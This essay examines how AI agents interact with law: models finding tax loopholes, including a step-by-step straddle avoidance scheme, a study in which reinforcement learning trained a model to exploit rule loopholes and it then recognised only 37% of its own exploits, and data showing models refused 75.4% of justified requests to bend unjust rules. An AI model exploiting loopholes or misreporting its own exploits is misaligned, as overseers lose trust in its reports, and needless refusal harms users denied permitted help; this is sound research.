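In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell sets out a "loophole principle". He argues that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people will generally fail to write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. His example is tax law, which governments have been rewriting for thousands of years without ending avoidance. Russell thinks the best solution would be a company that wants to pay its taxes. The principle fits his wider view that nobody can list and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat in advance (*Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, Quanta Magazine, 2020).

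The principle applies to a law-following agent whose principal wants a lower tax bill, because refusing to break the law does not remove the incentive to get around it. But some prohibitions have far fewer loopholes than tax law. Tax law depends on legal categories such as loans, dividends and residence, which lawyers can rearrange on paper. A ban on killing refers to a physical result, and it is hard to think of a lawful way to achieve it. Russell's argument is therefore strongest for tax, finance and company law.

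Bruce Schneier's *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) explains why societies have coped with loopholes so far. Finding one has taken expertise, time, creativity and luck, and people who find one may not exploit it because they worry about their reputation. American tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Many loopholes come from interactions between distant provisions, which people struggle to keep in mind together. The "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which Google and other companies used to shift profits to low-tax places, relied on the tax laws of three countries.

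Schneier also argues that the institutions that close loopholes work at a human pace and could not handle hundreds of new ones at once. In December 2017, when Americans tried to get around a new tax law's limit on deductions by paying the next year's property tax early, the tax authority ruled on the trick within days. But a mistake in the same law left some bereaved military families with surprise bills of $10,000 or more, and only Congress could correct it. Although nobody defended the mistake, Congress took two years to repeal the provision, in December 2019. Schneier was wrong when he wrote in 2021 that it was still there.

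In 2021 Schneier expected ambiguity to protect most human rules for some time, because a computer would need the rules in a formal language before it could search them for gaps. Language models have largely removed that protection because they work directly on the text of statutes.

### What models have found so far

The clearest example of a machine finding a new loophole comes from American tax law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reconstructed 36 known schemes for reducing tax, most of them from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. Reconstructing each one took an expert at least nine hours. They then gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, a client's circumstances and the client's goals, and asked for a scheme. A tax expert gave the top mark to schemes that would work under that law and made commercial sense. OpenAI's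 o1-preview earned it in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.

One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a *straddle*, a pair of financial bets in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of a fund that holds a straddle, and one side is down $100 while the other is up $100. The fund sells the losing side, which gives the taxpayer a $90 loss for tax purposes. Other investors then invest enough to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%, and later in the same tax year the fund sells the winning side. The taxpayer reports only $10 of the gain, leaving a net loss of $80 to set against other income, although the two bets cancelled out. Congress had restricted straddles decades earlier, but selling both sides in one year avoids the restriction.

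The researchers had already picked out the relevant provisions, and finding those is a large part of the search. The models were bad at recognising schemes that could not work. When the researchers changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that the scheme was bound to fail, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 still rated 20 of them as viable, and OpenAI's o3 rated 12. An agent with this weakness would sometimes break the law by following a scheme it had wrongly rated as viable.

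In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) study gaps that could disrupt a government. They borrow the term from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A legal zero-day is a new discovery about how a law works or how several laws interact. It must take effect immediately, without a lawsuit or an official decision, and come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count. It must also cause serious disruption and take weeks or months to fix.

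Their main example is the Australian citizenship crisis of 2017. The constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament since 1901, but a barrister in Perth checked New Zealand's records and found that a sitting senator was still a citizen there. Other members then discovered that they held foreign citizenships too. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the disruption lasted about 18 months. The example fits the definition only loosely, because the High Court had to rule on several of the cases. The rule was already known, since the court had applied it to candidates in 1992, but nobody had checked every member against the citizenship laws of other countries. The gap survived mainly because checking was tedious, so a tireless agent could have exposed it without any unusual legal skill.

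To test models, Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant serious flaws in existing legislation. In one puzzle, a few unremarkable-looking changes to definitions legalized conduct that the act was supposed to prohibit. Each model received the original and altered texts and had to find the problem, as if reviewing a bill for the Australian government. The best of six, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 10% of the time, and the worst, OpenAI's o4-mini, less than 2%. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 points, too large to rank the models reliably. Sadler and Sherburn expected human experts to do much better but did not test any. All six models date from spring 2025, and newer ones are far stronger at long technical reasoning, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

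A more recent experiment suggests that models can find loopholes without being told to look for them. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 32 real sets of rules from before certain loopholes were closed. They then used *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scores well, to train an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to get good results under those rules. They gave the model the rules and the scoring system but no instruction that mentioned loopholes. Each time it exploited one, the simulation added a rule against that trick and training continued. By the end, the model had rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real institutions later closed. Four other open-weight models found between 46% and 52%.

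Some of this success is probably memory, because these loopholes are publicly documented. The same model found 54% without any training when the researchers collected many answers from it. In a simulation of airline tickets, its plan included "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller books a cheap flight with a connection at the real destination and skips the last leg. Travellers have shared this trick for years. Another language model scored how well each plan worked, and its scores may not match how a real airline or regulator would react.

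The experiment is more informative about Russell's principle. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring system by up to twenty delayed the model's discovery of the first loophole, but it still found most of them. When Liu and colleagues extended training in five of the simulations from 10 rounds to 100, the model kept finding loopholes, and the later ones often satisfied the wording of the new rules while exploiting the same weakness. However, a language model had written those rules, and a good human drafter might have targeted the weakness better.

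When the researchers asked the trained model to review its own loopholes, it identified only 37% of them as exploitative. A developer who tells an agent not to exploit loopholes would therefore need a way to check that doesn't rely on the agent's own review.

### Exemptions designed for a few users

Kolt raises the problem that billions of agents could rapidly make small decisions that are each harmless but destructive in combination, even if every agent obeys the law and none is especially clever.

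An exemption for small users shows how such a gap could become harmful. In England, people with access to a river can generally take up to 20 cubic metres of water a day without a licence. Suppose a small river can spare 10,000 cubic metres a day and 1,000 properties have access to it, but only 60 owners currently pump water, averaging 5 cubic metres each, for a total of 300. If all 1,000 owners had AI agents managing their land and each agent pumped 5 cubic metres, the total would rise to 5,000, which the river could still spare. But if each agent pumped the full 20, because the water is free and the garden would benefit, the total would be 20,000, twice what the river can spare. Every owner would still be obeying the law and using the exemption as intended.

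| Owners who pump | Average per owner (m³ a day) | Total (m³ a day) | Share of what the river can spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 200% |

Legislators anticipated part of this problem. The exemption does not cover one large operation split into small parts, and ministers can change the threshold for a particular area. A limit of 10 cubic metres would bring the total in the example back to 10,000. But a farmer who needs 15 would then have to apply for a licence, so modest users would be burdened because everyone else used the exemption more heavily. A limit per person at least caps the number of allowances at the number of people, but that cap disappears if each company has its own allowance and an agent can register companies cheaply.

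American customs law has already been through something similar without AI. In 2016, Congress raised the value of goods each person could import duty-free from $200 to $800 a day. The exemption existed largely because collecting tiny sums was not worth the trouble. Online retailers such as Shein and Temu built businesses on sending parcels from China directly to individual buyers, and the number of parcels under the exemption rose from about 139 million in 2015 to 1.36 billion in 2024. The government suspended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for other countries that August. Trade politics strongly influenced the timing, and the higher limit had encouraged some of the growth. Still, a rule that made sense for occasional parcels worked differently once software and cheap shipping let nearly everyone use it.

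Actions can also become harmful at scale without relying on an exemption. Navigation apps send each driver along the fastest legal route. By 2018 they were sending so many commuters through Leonia, New Jersey, that the town closed about 60 streets to outsiders at rush hour. A judge struck down the ban that August because the town lacked state approval.

At least one government has openly counted on people not using what the law offered them. In 2024 the British government limited winter fuel payments to pensioners who received certain means-tested benefits, chiefly Pension Credit. In estimating the savings, it assumed that the share of eligible pensioners claiming Pension Credit would rise from 63% to 68%. Agents that filed claims for the rest would have cut the savings sharply. This is unusually direct evidence for the causal claim about lawmakers, because the assumption appeared in an official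 costing. But it concerns a budget, and ministers would have been very unlikely to say that they wanted a third of poor pensioners to miss out.

### How courts deal with compliance in form only

Courts have long held that a scheme can fail even if each step fits the words of a statute. In 1928 an American taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory, wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying the tax on a dividend. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it, dissolved it six days after creating it and received the shares as part of a "reorganization", which the statute taxed more lightly. The Supreme Court ruled against her in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). The steps followed the text, but the Court held that this was not the kind of reorganization Congress had meant because the second company had no business purpose.

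The case is a source of the *economic-substance doctrine*, which Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. The scheme o1-preview invented might well fail this test, because the two sides of a straddle cancel out.

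Other countries have a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of a scheme that no specific rule prohibits. Under the British version, from 2013, a scheme is abusive if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, and an independent panel gives its opinion before the authority acts. European Union law has a broader doctrine of *abuse of rights*, which the Vienna court's ruling on the fonts letters resembles. In the leading case, the German company Emsland-Stärke claimed export subsidies for potato products it sent to Switzerland and brought straight back on the same transport. The EU's top court said a national court could find abuse if the company had met the formal conditions without achieving the purpose of the rules, and had created those conditions artificially to gain an advantage.

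These doctrines support Johnston's reply, in *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023), to critics who think any set of rules will have fatal loopholes. Johnston agrees that a short, fixed list of rules would fail, but argues that law is a large body of rules that people keep drafting, litigating and amending. Russell's principle is much harder to apply when a judge can reject a loophole after somebody has used it.

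But a judge can do so only after an official has noticed the scheme, investigated it and brought a case, or after the scheme's user has challenged a tax demand. Gregory's case took about six years from the transaction to the final ruling. Emsland-Stärke exported its potato products in 1987, and the EU court ruled in 2000. Since 2004, Britain has tried to shorten the delay by making promoters report new tax schemes to the tax authority soon after offering them. This works best when a promoter sells the same scheme to many clients, but an AI agent could design a different one for each client.

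The delay also makes it harder to say what a law-abiding agent should do. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a "viable" scheme, which has enough legal basis to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses it, from a "correct" one, which would survive in court. Many schemes are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope nobody will check. An agent that rejected only schemes with no legal basis would depend on underenforcement, much like a driver who treats 34 mph as the limit. An agent that used only schemes it expected to survive in court would already be applying the anti-avoidance doctrines to itself. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, treat whether to read rules by their text or their purpose as a design decision, and describe legal compliance as a minimum that other safeguards should add to.

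Courts are reluctant to use anti-avoidance doctrines to extend criminal statutes, because people are entitled to know in advance what the law will punish them for. The doctrines would not save the river either. Its owners want the water and use it on their gardens, so a court would have nothing artificial to reject.

### What happened with companies

Companies already have abilities that no individual has, and they have long looked for loopholes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, compares a company that pays lawyers to find legal ways to avoid tax with an AI system that earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Kolt accepts that the law has dealt with powerful organisations for centuries, but calls its record "mixed".

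The Double Irish shows both sides of that record. Ireland announced in 2014 that it would close the scheme, after newspapers had been explaining it for years, and let companies already using it continue until the end of 2020. Many governments have since gone further by adopting a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational groups. A group that pays less than the minimum has to make up the difference, so a clever scheme saves it much less. But in January 2026 the participating governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the tax's main provisions.

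The Double Irish also weakens the idea that gaps survive mainly because they are hard to find. It stayed open long after it was widely known because companies and some governments benefited from it. Schneier notes that lobbyists even get loopholes written into tax law. Making gaps easier to find doesn't affect those that legislators already know about and have decided to keep.

The comparison has limits, because a company still acts through people. Schneier points out that employees have limited time and worry about punishment, which restrains even a business that cares only about profit. Many good tax lawyers also charge over $1,000 an hour, so a complicated scheme is worthwhile only for someone with a lot of tax to avoid. If an AI agent could design one for a few dollars, a shopkeeper could use it too.

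Schneier expects the loopholes that AI finds to favour the rich and powerful, because they will control the best systems. That seems likely while such systems are scarce. If everyone had them, the tax system might lose more money but treat people more equally. Legislators would also be under more pressure to act, because a loophole that costs the treasury billions in a year is much harder to ignore than one that a few hundred wealthy families use quietly for decades.

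### Searching for gaps before a law takes effect

Schneier suggests that a legislator, a journalist or a watchdog group could use an AI system to run the same search on a bill and publish the loopholes before anyone votes. In the long run, he expects this to help people who close loopholes more than people who exploit them, but only after a dangerous period in which agents search the laws already in force. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), by Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles, describes a prototype in which simulated taxpayers explore a formal model of tax law and reveal which sequences of actions are suspiciously profitable. Translating the law into such a model takes a lot of expert work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues avoid that step by using language models. They have shared all 36 of their schemes with researchers at the American tax authority but published only five.

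After a gap is found, somebody still has to write a rule that closes it and persuade a legislature to pass it. Liu and colleagues found in their experiments that model-written rules often failed to close the gap, and they advise having human experts check any loophole a model proposes.

One of their simulations also shows that discovering a gap may achieve little by itself. It used the American law on generic medicines, under which the maker of a branded drug can sue a cheaper competitor and automatically delay its approval by 30 months. The model first stacked several such delays, using a gap that Congress closed in 2003. It then turned to paying competitors to stay out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later it reached "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before the generic version arrives. Bills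 to prohibit this are already before Congress but have not passed.

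## Laws that change because people break them

Legislatures can repeal a bad law before anyone breaks it, but they often wait until many people have. If everyone obeyed, or if the state caught everyone who didn't, some of the pressure for reform might disappear. Underenforcement would then do more than make existing laws bearable, because it would also help to improve them. The usual account of how this happens has four steps:

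1. Some people break a rule.
2. Others see them do it and notice that little harm follows.
3. People who want the rule changed find one another and organise.
4. They persuade a legislature to repeal it, or win a test case, in which somebody charged under the rule challenges it in court.

Schneier (2013), in *The Value of Breaking the Law*, quotes an essay by the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike, who doubts that voters in Colorado and Washington would have legalised cannabis if nobody there had ever used it. Marlinspike's other example is Minnesota, which legalised same-sex marriage in 2013 but had a law against sodomy until 2001. One reader of the post replied that people could try such things somewhere else. That works only if some other place is more lenient, as it was for Coloradans, who could look at the Netherlands, where small cannabis sales had been tolerated since the 1970s.

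Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, compares legal change with evolution. Natural selection needs genetic variation, and Custers thinks legislators and judges similarly need people who deviate from the rules, because deviations give them alternatives to choose from and signal that a rule has become unfair. He accepts that parliaments can change rules without any breach and that most deviations are no improvement. He rejects a right to break the law but would let officials decide when to be lenient, provided they explain each departure from the rule.

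The comparison with evolution is imperfect because mutations arise without foresight, while legislators can imagine a different rule, commission a study or copy a neighbouring country. Lawbreaking is therefore one of several sources of ideas and evidence for legal change, and its importance has to be checked for each reform.

### How American sodomy laws ended

Until 1961 every American state punished sodomy, a term that usually covered oral and anal sex. Illinois repealed its law that year while adopting much of the Model Penal Code, whose drafters had recommended not punishing private sex between consenting adults. By 1986 about half the states had dropped their laws, mostly while rewriting their criminal codes, and many did so without a mass movement or a defendant's challenge.

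These laws changed partly because people broke them. The drafters argued that the laws undermined respect for law by penalising something many people did, that the conduct was private and harmed nobody else, and that arbitrary enforcement invited blackmail. If everyone had obeyed, only the argument about harm would have applied, and the drafters would have had less evidence for it.

In 1997, the American lawyer Stoddard counted twenty-two states that still had such laws. The Supreme Court had upheld Georgia's in 1986, by five votes to four, after police arrested Michael Hardwick in his own bedroom. Justice Lewis Powell cast the deciding vote. According to his biographer, Powell told one of his clerks, who was gay, that he had never known a gay man. When people have to break a law in secret, others may never see that breaking it does little harm, even if many people do it.

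The Court reversed itself in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), striking down the sodomy laws that remained in thirteen states. Texas police had entered John Lawrence's flat after a false report of an armed man, and charged him and Tyron Garner with having sex. The law professor Dale Carpenter, who later interviewed many of the people involved, concluded that the two men had probably not been having sex, which would mean that the case required a criminal charge but not an actual violation of the law.

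Marlinspike's example is Minnesota, where a judge struck down the state's sodomy law in a civil suit by plaintiffs nobody was prosecuting. Lawbreaking probably mattered most much earlier, when it gave reformers evidence that the law did not match how people lived.

### Why obedient people sometimes cannot sue

The Minnesota plaintiffs used a *declaratory judgment*, a ruling on what the law is, which a court can give without anyone being on trial. The US Supreme Court held in 1974 that a person who faces a genuine threat of prosecution need not risk arrest before challenging a statute. Test cases therefore seem possible without a breach, but only where the threat is real, and underenforcement can remove that threat.

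Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives since 1879. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to decide a challenge by a doctor and several patients because the state had hardly ever enforced the ban. Estelle Griswold then opened a birth control clinic in New Haven, and police arrested her within days. Her conviction and $100 fine gave the Court a case it would decide, and in 1965 it struck down the ban. The Texas Supreme Court turned away a civil challenge to that state's sodomy law in 1994 for similar reasons. Because enforcement was so lax, somebody in each state had to face a charge before a court would rule on the law. If the states had enforced these laws strictly, people who obeyed them could have sued much earlier.

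Civil disobedience depends more directly on lawbreaking, because people protest by openly breaking a law. Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, points out that nobody can protest this way against a rule that is impossible to break, and gives Rosa Parks as an example. Her arrest for keeping her bus seat in 1955 set off the Montgomery bus boycott. But the ruling that ended segregation on the city's buses came in a separate civil suit by four other women, at least two of whom police had also arrested for keeping their seats.

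Some famous disobedience was arguably lawful. In 1961 the freedom riders, Black and white passengers travelling together, defied segregation on bus routes through the South. The Supreme Court had already ruled against segregation in interstate travel. *Civil Disobedience*, a *Gonzaga Law Review* article from the early 1970s, explains that federal enforcement was missing until the rides brought it about through the Interstate Commerce Commission. An AI agent could have booked the riders' tickets if it knew that federal law overrides state law, but would have refused if it deferred to local police.

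### When nobody can break the rule

Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, warns that perfect enforcement would make it harder for society to build momentum to change unjust or unwise laws. Rich, in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), objects that Mulligan distinguishes prevention from surveillance but does not consider them separately. The difference matters for reform because perfect surveillance produces more defendants, each of whom can challenge the law, whereas perfect prevention produces none.

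Rich uses the term *impossibility structure* for a government measure that makes a crime effectively impossible. If Virginia had been able to make interracial marriage impossible, Richard and Mildred Loving would not have been convicted, and could not have brought the appeal that led the Supreme Court to strike down such bans in 1967. Rich adds that prevention removes the public trial at which people might argue about a law, and that some people may never realise that the government has taken an option away.

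Rich still thinks prevention can be acceptable, and gives the example of sensors that would stop a drunk person from starting a car. Drunk driving killed more than 10,000 Americans in 2009. A blood alcohol measurement largely defines the crime, and few people consider the ban fundamentally unjust, so prevention would save many lives while doing little to hinder legal reform. Congress told the road safety regulator in 2021 to require such technology in new cars, but the regulator missed its 2024 deadline. By contrast, Rich says preventive structures should not put substantial barriers in the way of political protest, which would rule out a device that made sit-ins impossible.

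Laws that seem uncontroversial now but may look unjust in fifty years are harder to judge. Fallon argues in *Imperfect Protection Against Perfect Enforcement* that the Fourth Amendment should protect some room for lawbreaking, because American courts currently give no protection against technology that detects only illegal conduct. But judges could hardly extend that room to burglary, so they would have to choose which offences deserve it, and that would come close to deciding which laws are bad.

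Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, worries that under perfect compliance, people who never have to decide whether to follow a rule may lose practice in moral judgement, and with it the ability to criticise the law. Günther also discusses personalised rules, such as a speed limit that AI calculates for one driver on one rainy afternoon. Since nobody would know which rules applied to anyone else, citizens would find it hard to put themselves in one another's place and, presumably, to organise against a shared grievance. These arguments are philosophical and not backed by measurements. Günther concedes that it would be difficult to object to technology that stops speeding or drunk driving, but the concern is how much of life such technology covers.

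### Repeal through strict enforcement

Strict enforcement can also speed up reform. In his 1869 inaugural address, President Ulysses Grant said he knew no way to get bad laws repealed "so effective as their stringent execution". A reader of Schneier's post made the same point about American speed limits, which drivers tolerate partly because they can ignore them. The history of the national 55 mph limit supports both views. Huge numbers of drivers broke it, which gave its opponents an argument, but it lasted from 1974 to 1995, perhaps because it was so easy to break.

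Custers cites blasphemy laws as an example of how outdated rules die out. Many Western countries stopped enforcing these laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. In Denmark, though, prosecutors charged a man in 2017 for burning a Quran, the first blasphemy charge there since 1971, and parliament repealed the law within months. Both the man's act and the decision to prosecute him contributed to the repeal. Denmark partly reversed the reform in 2023, when it banned the improper treatment of religious texts after a series of Quran burnings.

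People who dislike strict enforcement may attack the enforcement and leave the rule alone. In the 1970s the US government briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the driver fastened a seat belt. Congress forbade the requirement after a public outcry, which Rich describes. The episode suggests that people do notice prevention when it is as obvious as a car that won't start. Similarly, the Iowa Senate voted in 2018 to ban traffic cameras without proposing to raise the speed limits they enforced, though the ban never became law.

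Breaking a law can also lead to harsher enforcement. The Volokh Conspiracy (2022), a legal blog, observes that some people who think a law slightly unwise will still want it enforced, because they think open defiance teaches contempt for all laws. Its example is William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition before it began because it would be hard to enforce, but as Chief Justice supported severe measures against bootleggers, including warrantless wiretapping. Even the federal commission that documented widespread drinking did not recommend repeal in 1931, although repeal came two years later.

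In *Imagining Perfect Surveillance*, Re (2016) uses fiction to explore why detecting every crime might not lead to repeal. A speaker in 2031 looks back on the Watcher, a machine that has reported almost every crime for five years. Many people had expected it to end harsh drug laws, since prosecutors would have to charge the children of the powerful too. Instead, the Watcher publishes offenders' names, and the stigma makes it hard for them to campaign. Those with connections ask officials for mercy rather than trying to change the law. Other people stop taking drugs, so fewer have a reason to want reform. The story is not evidence of what would happen, but these reactions are plausible, and together they show that Grant's method depends on who gets caught.

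Segregation is the clearest historical counterexample to Grant. Southern states enforced it harshly for decades without voters pressing for repeal, because the states kept most Black citizens from voting. Custers makes a similar point about apartheid South Africa, where the procedures for changing the rules were as unfair as the rules. Strict enforcement is most likely to bring repeal when the people it affects have political power and can tell which law is responsible. When those people cannot vote or have to hide, reform depends much more on disobedience, outside pressure or the courts.

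### How much conduct would pass through obedient agents

A law-abiding AI agent doesn't prevent its user from breaking the law on their own. Griswold could have opened her clinic even if an agent had refused to order the supplies. The effect on reform therefore depends on how much of an activity people hand over to agents.

Suppose that 10,000 people a year break an unpopular licensing rule, that officials charge one in 500 of them, and that one in 20 of those charged challenges the rule in court. The result is 20 charges and one challenge a year. If obedient agents did half of the activity instead, a challenge would come every two years on average, and if they did 90% of it, every ten years. A campaign group could avoid the delay by finding one volunteer to break the rule, as Griswold did. The group would find it much harder to replace the 9,000 ordinary breaches a year that had shown other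 people how little harm followed.

Agents are unlikely to have much influence on private sexual conduct, so a sodomy law would be among the least affected. They would have more influence on payments, deliveries, publishing and business licensing. American cannabis sellers have already faced some restrictions on payments, because most banks refused them accounts while federal law prohibited the drug. The sellers used cash instead, and about half the states still legalised recreational use. If agents handled nearly every purchase, sellers might have no such alternative.

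Obedient agents would also prevent some breaches that help mainly the people who commit them. In December 2014 the taxi company Uber launched in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. The city sued, Uber suspended the service, and the council legalised such services the following April. An agent that refused to dispatch unlicensed cars would have forced Uber to lobby before launching. Changing laws by breaking them tends to favour those who can pay for lawyers, and a city may reasonably prefer to debate a change before it happens.

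Current models already refuse to help with many breaches that seem justified. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 model configurations on requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. The rules came from landlords and employers as well as governments. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, even when helping would have raised no separate safety concern. They discussed the reason against the rule in more than half the cases, but usually still refused. The study excluded requests to draft a complaint or find a lawyer, so it does not show whether the same models would help somebody change a rule lawfully.

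An AI agent that obeys the law can still do much of the work of legal reform. It could draft a petition, find other people with the same grievance or prepare a suit for a declaratory judgment. It would be least useful where courts will not hear a case until somebody has broken the law, and where the government punishes even peaceful campaigning. Kolt and colleagues say that AI systems must not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery, but warn that letting them choose which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

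Obedient agents could also make people notice the effects of a bad law, as Grant wanted, but only if their users know that the law is the cause. If an agent tells a shopkeeper that it cannot accept a delivery because of a 1950s licensing rule, the shopkeeper may write to a councillor. But if the agent switches to a more expensive supplier without explaining why, the shopkeeper pays more and never learns that the rule exists.

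## What happens when rules are followed to the letter

In a *work-to-rule*, employees press for better pay or conditions by following all of their employer's regulations in full, including the slow ones that everybody normally hurries through. They stay at work, but output falls. This is the closest thing to a large trial of literal obedience by human beings, although the participants want it to go badly.

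### Railways and airports that slowed down

Britain's three railway unions began a work-to-rule at midnight on Sunday 16 April 1972. *Railwaymen told to hold ballot* (The Press, 1972) reported that the country's 300,000 railwaymen wanted a 16% pay rise and had refused 12%. Thousands of London commuters waited for trains that never ran, and police went to several stations after attacks on staff. On the first day, the employment secretary told Parliament of "extensive and serious dislocation" (Hansard, 1972). The Post Office had no exact figures but said that many letters arrived a day late and parcels two days late (Hansard, 1972). By 25 April the unions had ended the work-to-rule, and trains were running almost normally.

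Doorey (2011), in *The TTC and "Work to Rule"*, explains how a harmless rule could delay trains. Drivers had to satisfy themselves that the engine was in proper order before setting off, and the rule set no time limit. A driver who spends twenty minutes on the check instead of his usual five is still following the rule, but his late departure may hold up the trains behind him.

Working to the rulebook caused only part of the disruption. The unions also banned overtime and work on Sundays and rest days, which would have cut services even if every driver had checked his engine at the usual speed. Nobody seems to have measured the two effects separately.

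In *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the Court of Appeal held that railwaymen had broken their contracts by reading some of their employer's rules too literally and ignoring another, which told them to make every effort to prevent avoidable delay. The government wanted a compulsory ballot of the men, which it could get only if they were breaking their contracts. The unions had argued that nobody breaks a contract by obeying the employer's own rules. Lord Denning, the senior judge, said that staff must fit the rules together sensibly and read them in the light of how people have applied them in practice.

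The case shows that a rulebook can contain enough open-ended duties for staff to stop a railway by choosing the most damaging reading of each, but not that staff who read the rules honestly would stop it too.

An AI agent that read rules literally would not be trying to disrupt anything, and Denning thought that obeying the rulebook would be "all very well if done in good faith". On his reasoning, the railway would have had no legal complaint against a well-meaning driver who was too thorough. It would have had to rewrite the rule, perhaps by setting a time for the engine check. An employer can do that quickly because the rules are its own, but the user of an AI agent can't rewrite a statute.

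Courts have since narrowed Denning's principle. Thompsons' *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited* discusses a dispute in which dockers in Bermuda refused overtime. The Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, held in 2002 that the overtime was voluntary, so refusing it did not break their contracts. Workers may therefore withhold favours, even to put pressure on an employer, but they may not interpret their duties perversely. A literal agent with good intentions could still cause trouble both by overdoing its duties and by never doing anything extra.

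In the summer of 1968, PATCO, the new union of American air traffic controllers, started "Operation Air Safety", in which members refused to squeeze planes too close together. *Unfriendly skies*, a history that takes the controllers' side, says that the government hired no controllers between 1964 and 1968 although traffic was growing fast, and that staff had been breaking the government's safety rules to prevent delays. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz list slowdowns or sickouts by controllers in six different years, beginning with 1968.

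The effect on passengers is hard to isolate. Aviation Week's *Business & Commercial Aviation News From September 1968* describes delays of two to four hours in bad weather at New York's three main airports, but there were so few controllers that waits would have been long anyway.

The minimum distance between aircraft is a number, so the controllers could follow the rule to the letter without twisting its meaning. If their account is right, the airlines' schedules required more landings than the rules allowed, and daily rule-breaking had hidden the shortage. In 1969 the Federal Aviation Administration limited the number of flights per hour at five busy airports, which brought the schedules closer to what the system could handle. Landes and Posner used the same tolerance of close spacing as an example of sensible discretion, while the controllers called it dangerous. Settling which of them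 was right would take records of near misses before and during the slowdown, because delays don't show whether the spacing was safe.

### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

Human staff know roughly how strict their colleagues and managers expect them to be. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues studied what happens when programmers have to put that knowledge into software. A sensor recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers each independently wrote a program that compared the recorded speeds with the speed limits and issued mock tickets. One group was told to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. A third worked from a detailed specification that had gone through legal review.

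The programs all used the same data, but their results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the speed limit, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*. Counting every reading separately can produce more than 500 tickets for a single commute, the figure Hartzog and colleagues later cited. A legally reviewed specification reduced the differences between programs but did not eliminate them.

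The programs diverged mainly because speeding laws leave open when one offence ends and the next begins. A police officer with a radar gun measures a car once and writes one ticket, so the question rarely arises. A programmer working with a continuous sensor record has to answer it. Suppose a car is 3 mph over the limit for 40 seconds, drops below it for five seconds, and is then 3 mph over for another minute. With one reading per second, a program that counts readings issues 100 tickets, one that counts unbroken stretches issues two, one that counts journeys issues one, and one that ignores the first 5 mph over the limit issues none.

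Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) mentions the choice of whether to tolerate small excesses as another reason for the differences. Strictness also had an awkward result on hills, where the car exceeded the limit even though the driver had set the cruise control to exactly that speed. Practical Ethics treats this as an argument for a margin, because drivers can't control their speed precisely enough to comply at every moment.

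The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and the other would have agreed if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

The experiment suggests that "the letter of the law" can be a misleading phrase. A hundred tickets are no more faithful to the text of a speed limit than one, because the text sets a speed without saying how to count violations. The programmers had no legal training, and a real agency would presumably settle such questions before fining anybody. But adding lawyers may not be enough. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) gave fifteen teams part of the US Bankruptcy Code and asked them to build a tool telling ordinary people how it applied to them. Six of the teams paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The tools mostly gave wrong advice,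 typically making the law look stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors.

Major League Baseball has spent longer than any of these teams turning a written rule into software. An umpire has to decide whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, which the rulebook defines as the space over home plate from just below the batter's kneecap to halfway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the league began testing automatic calls in 2019 and needed seven years to settle on a system. Cameras could track the ball well enough, but the league struggled to decide which zone to enforce, because umpires had never called exactly the one in the rulebook.

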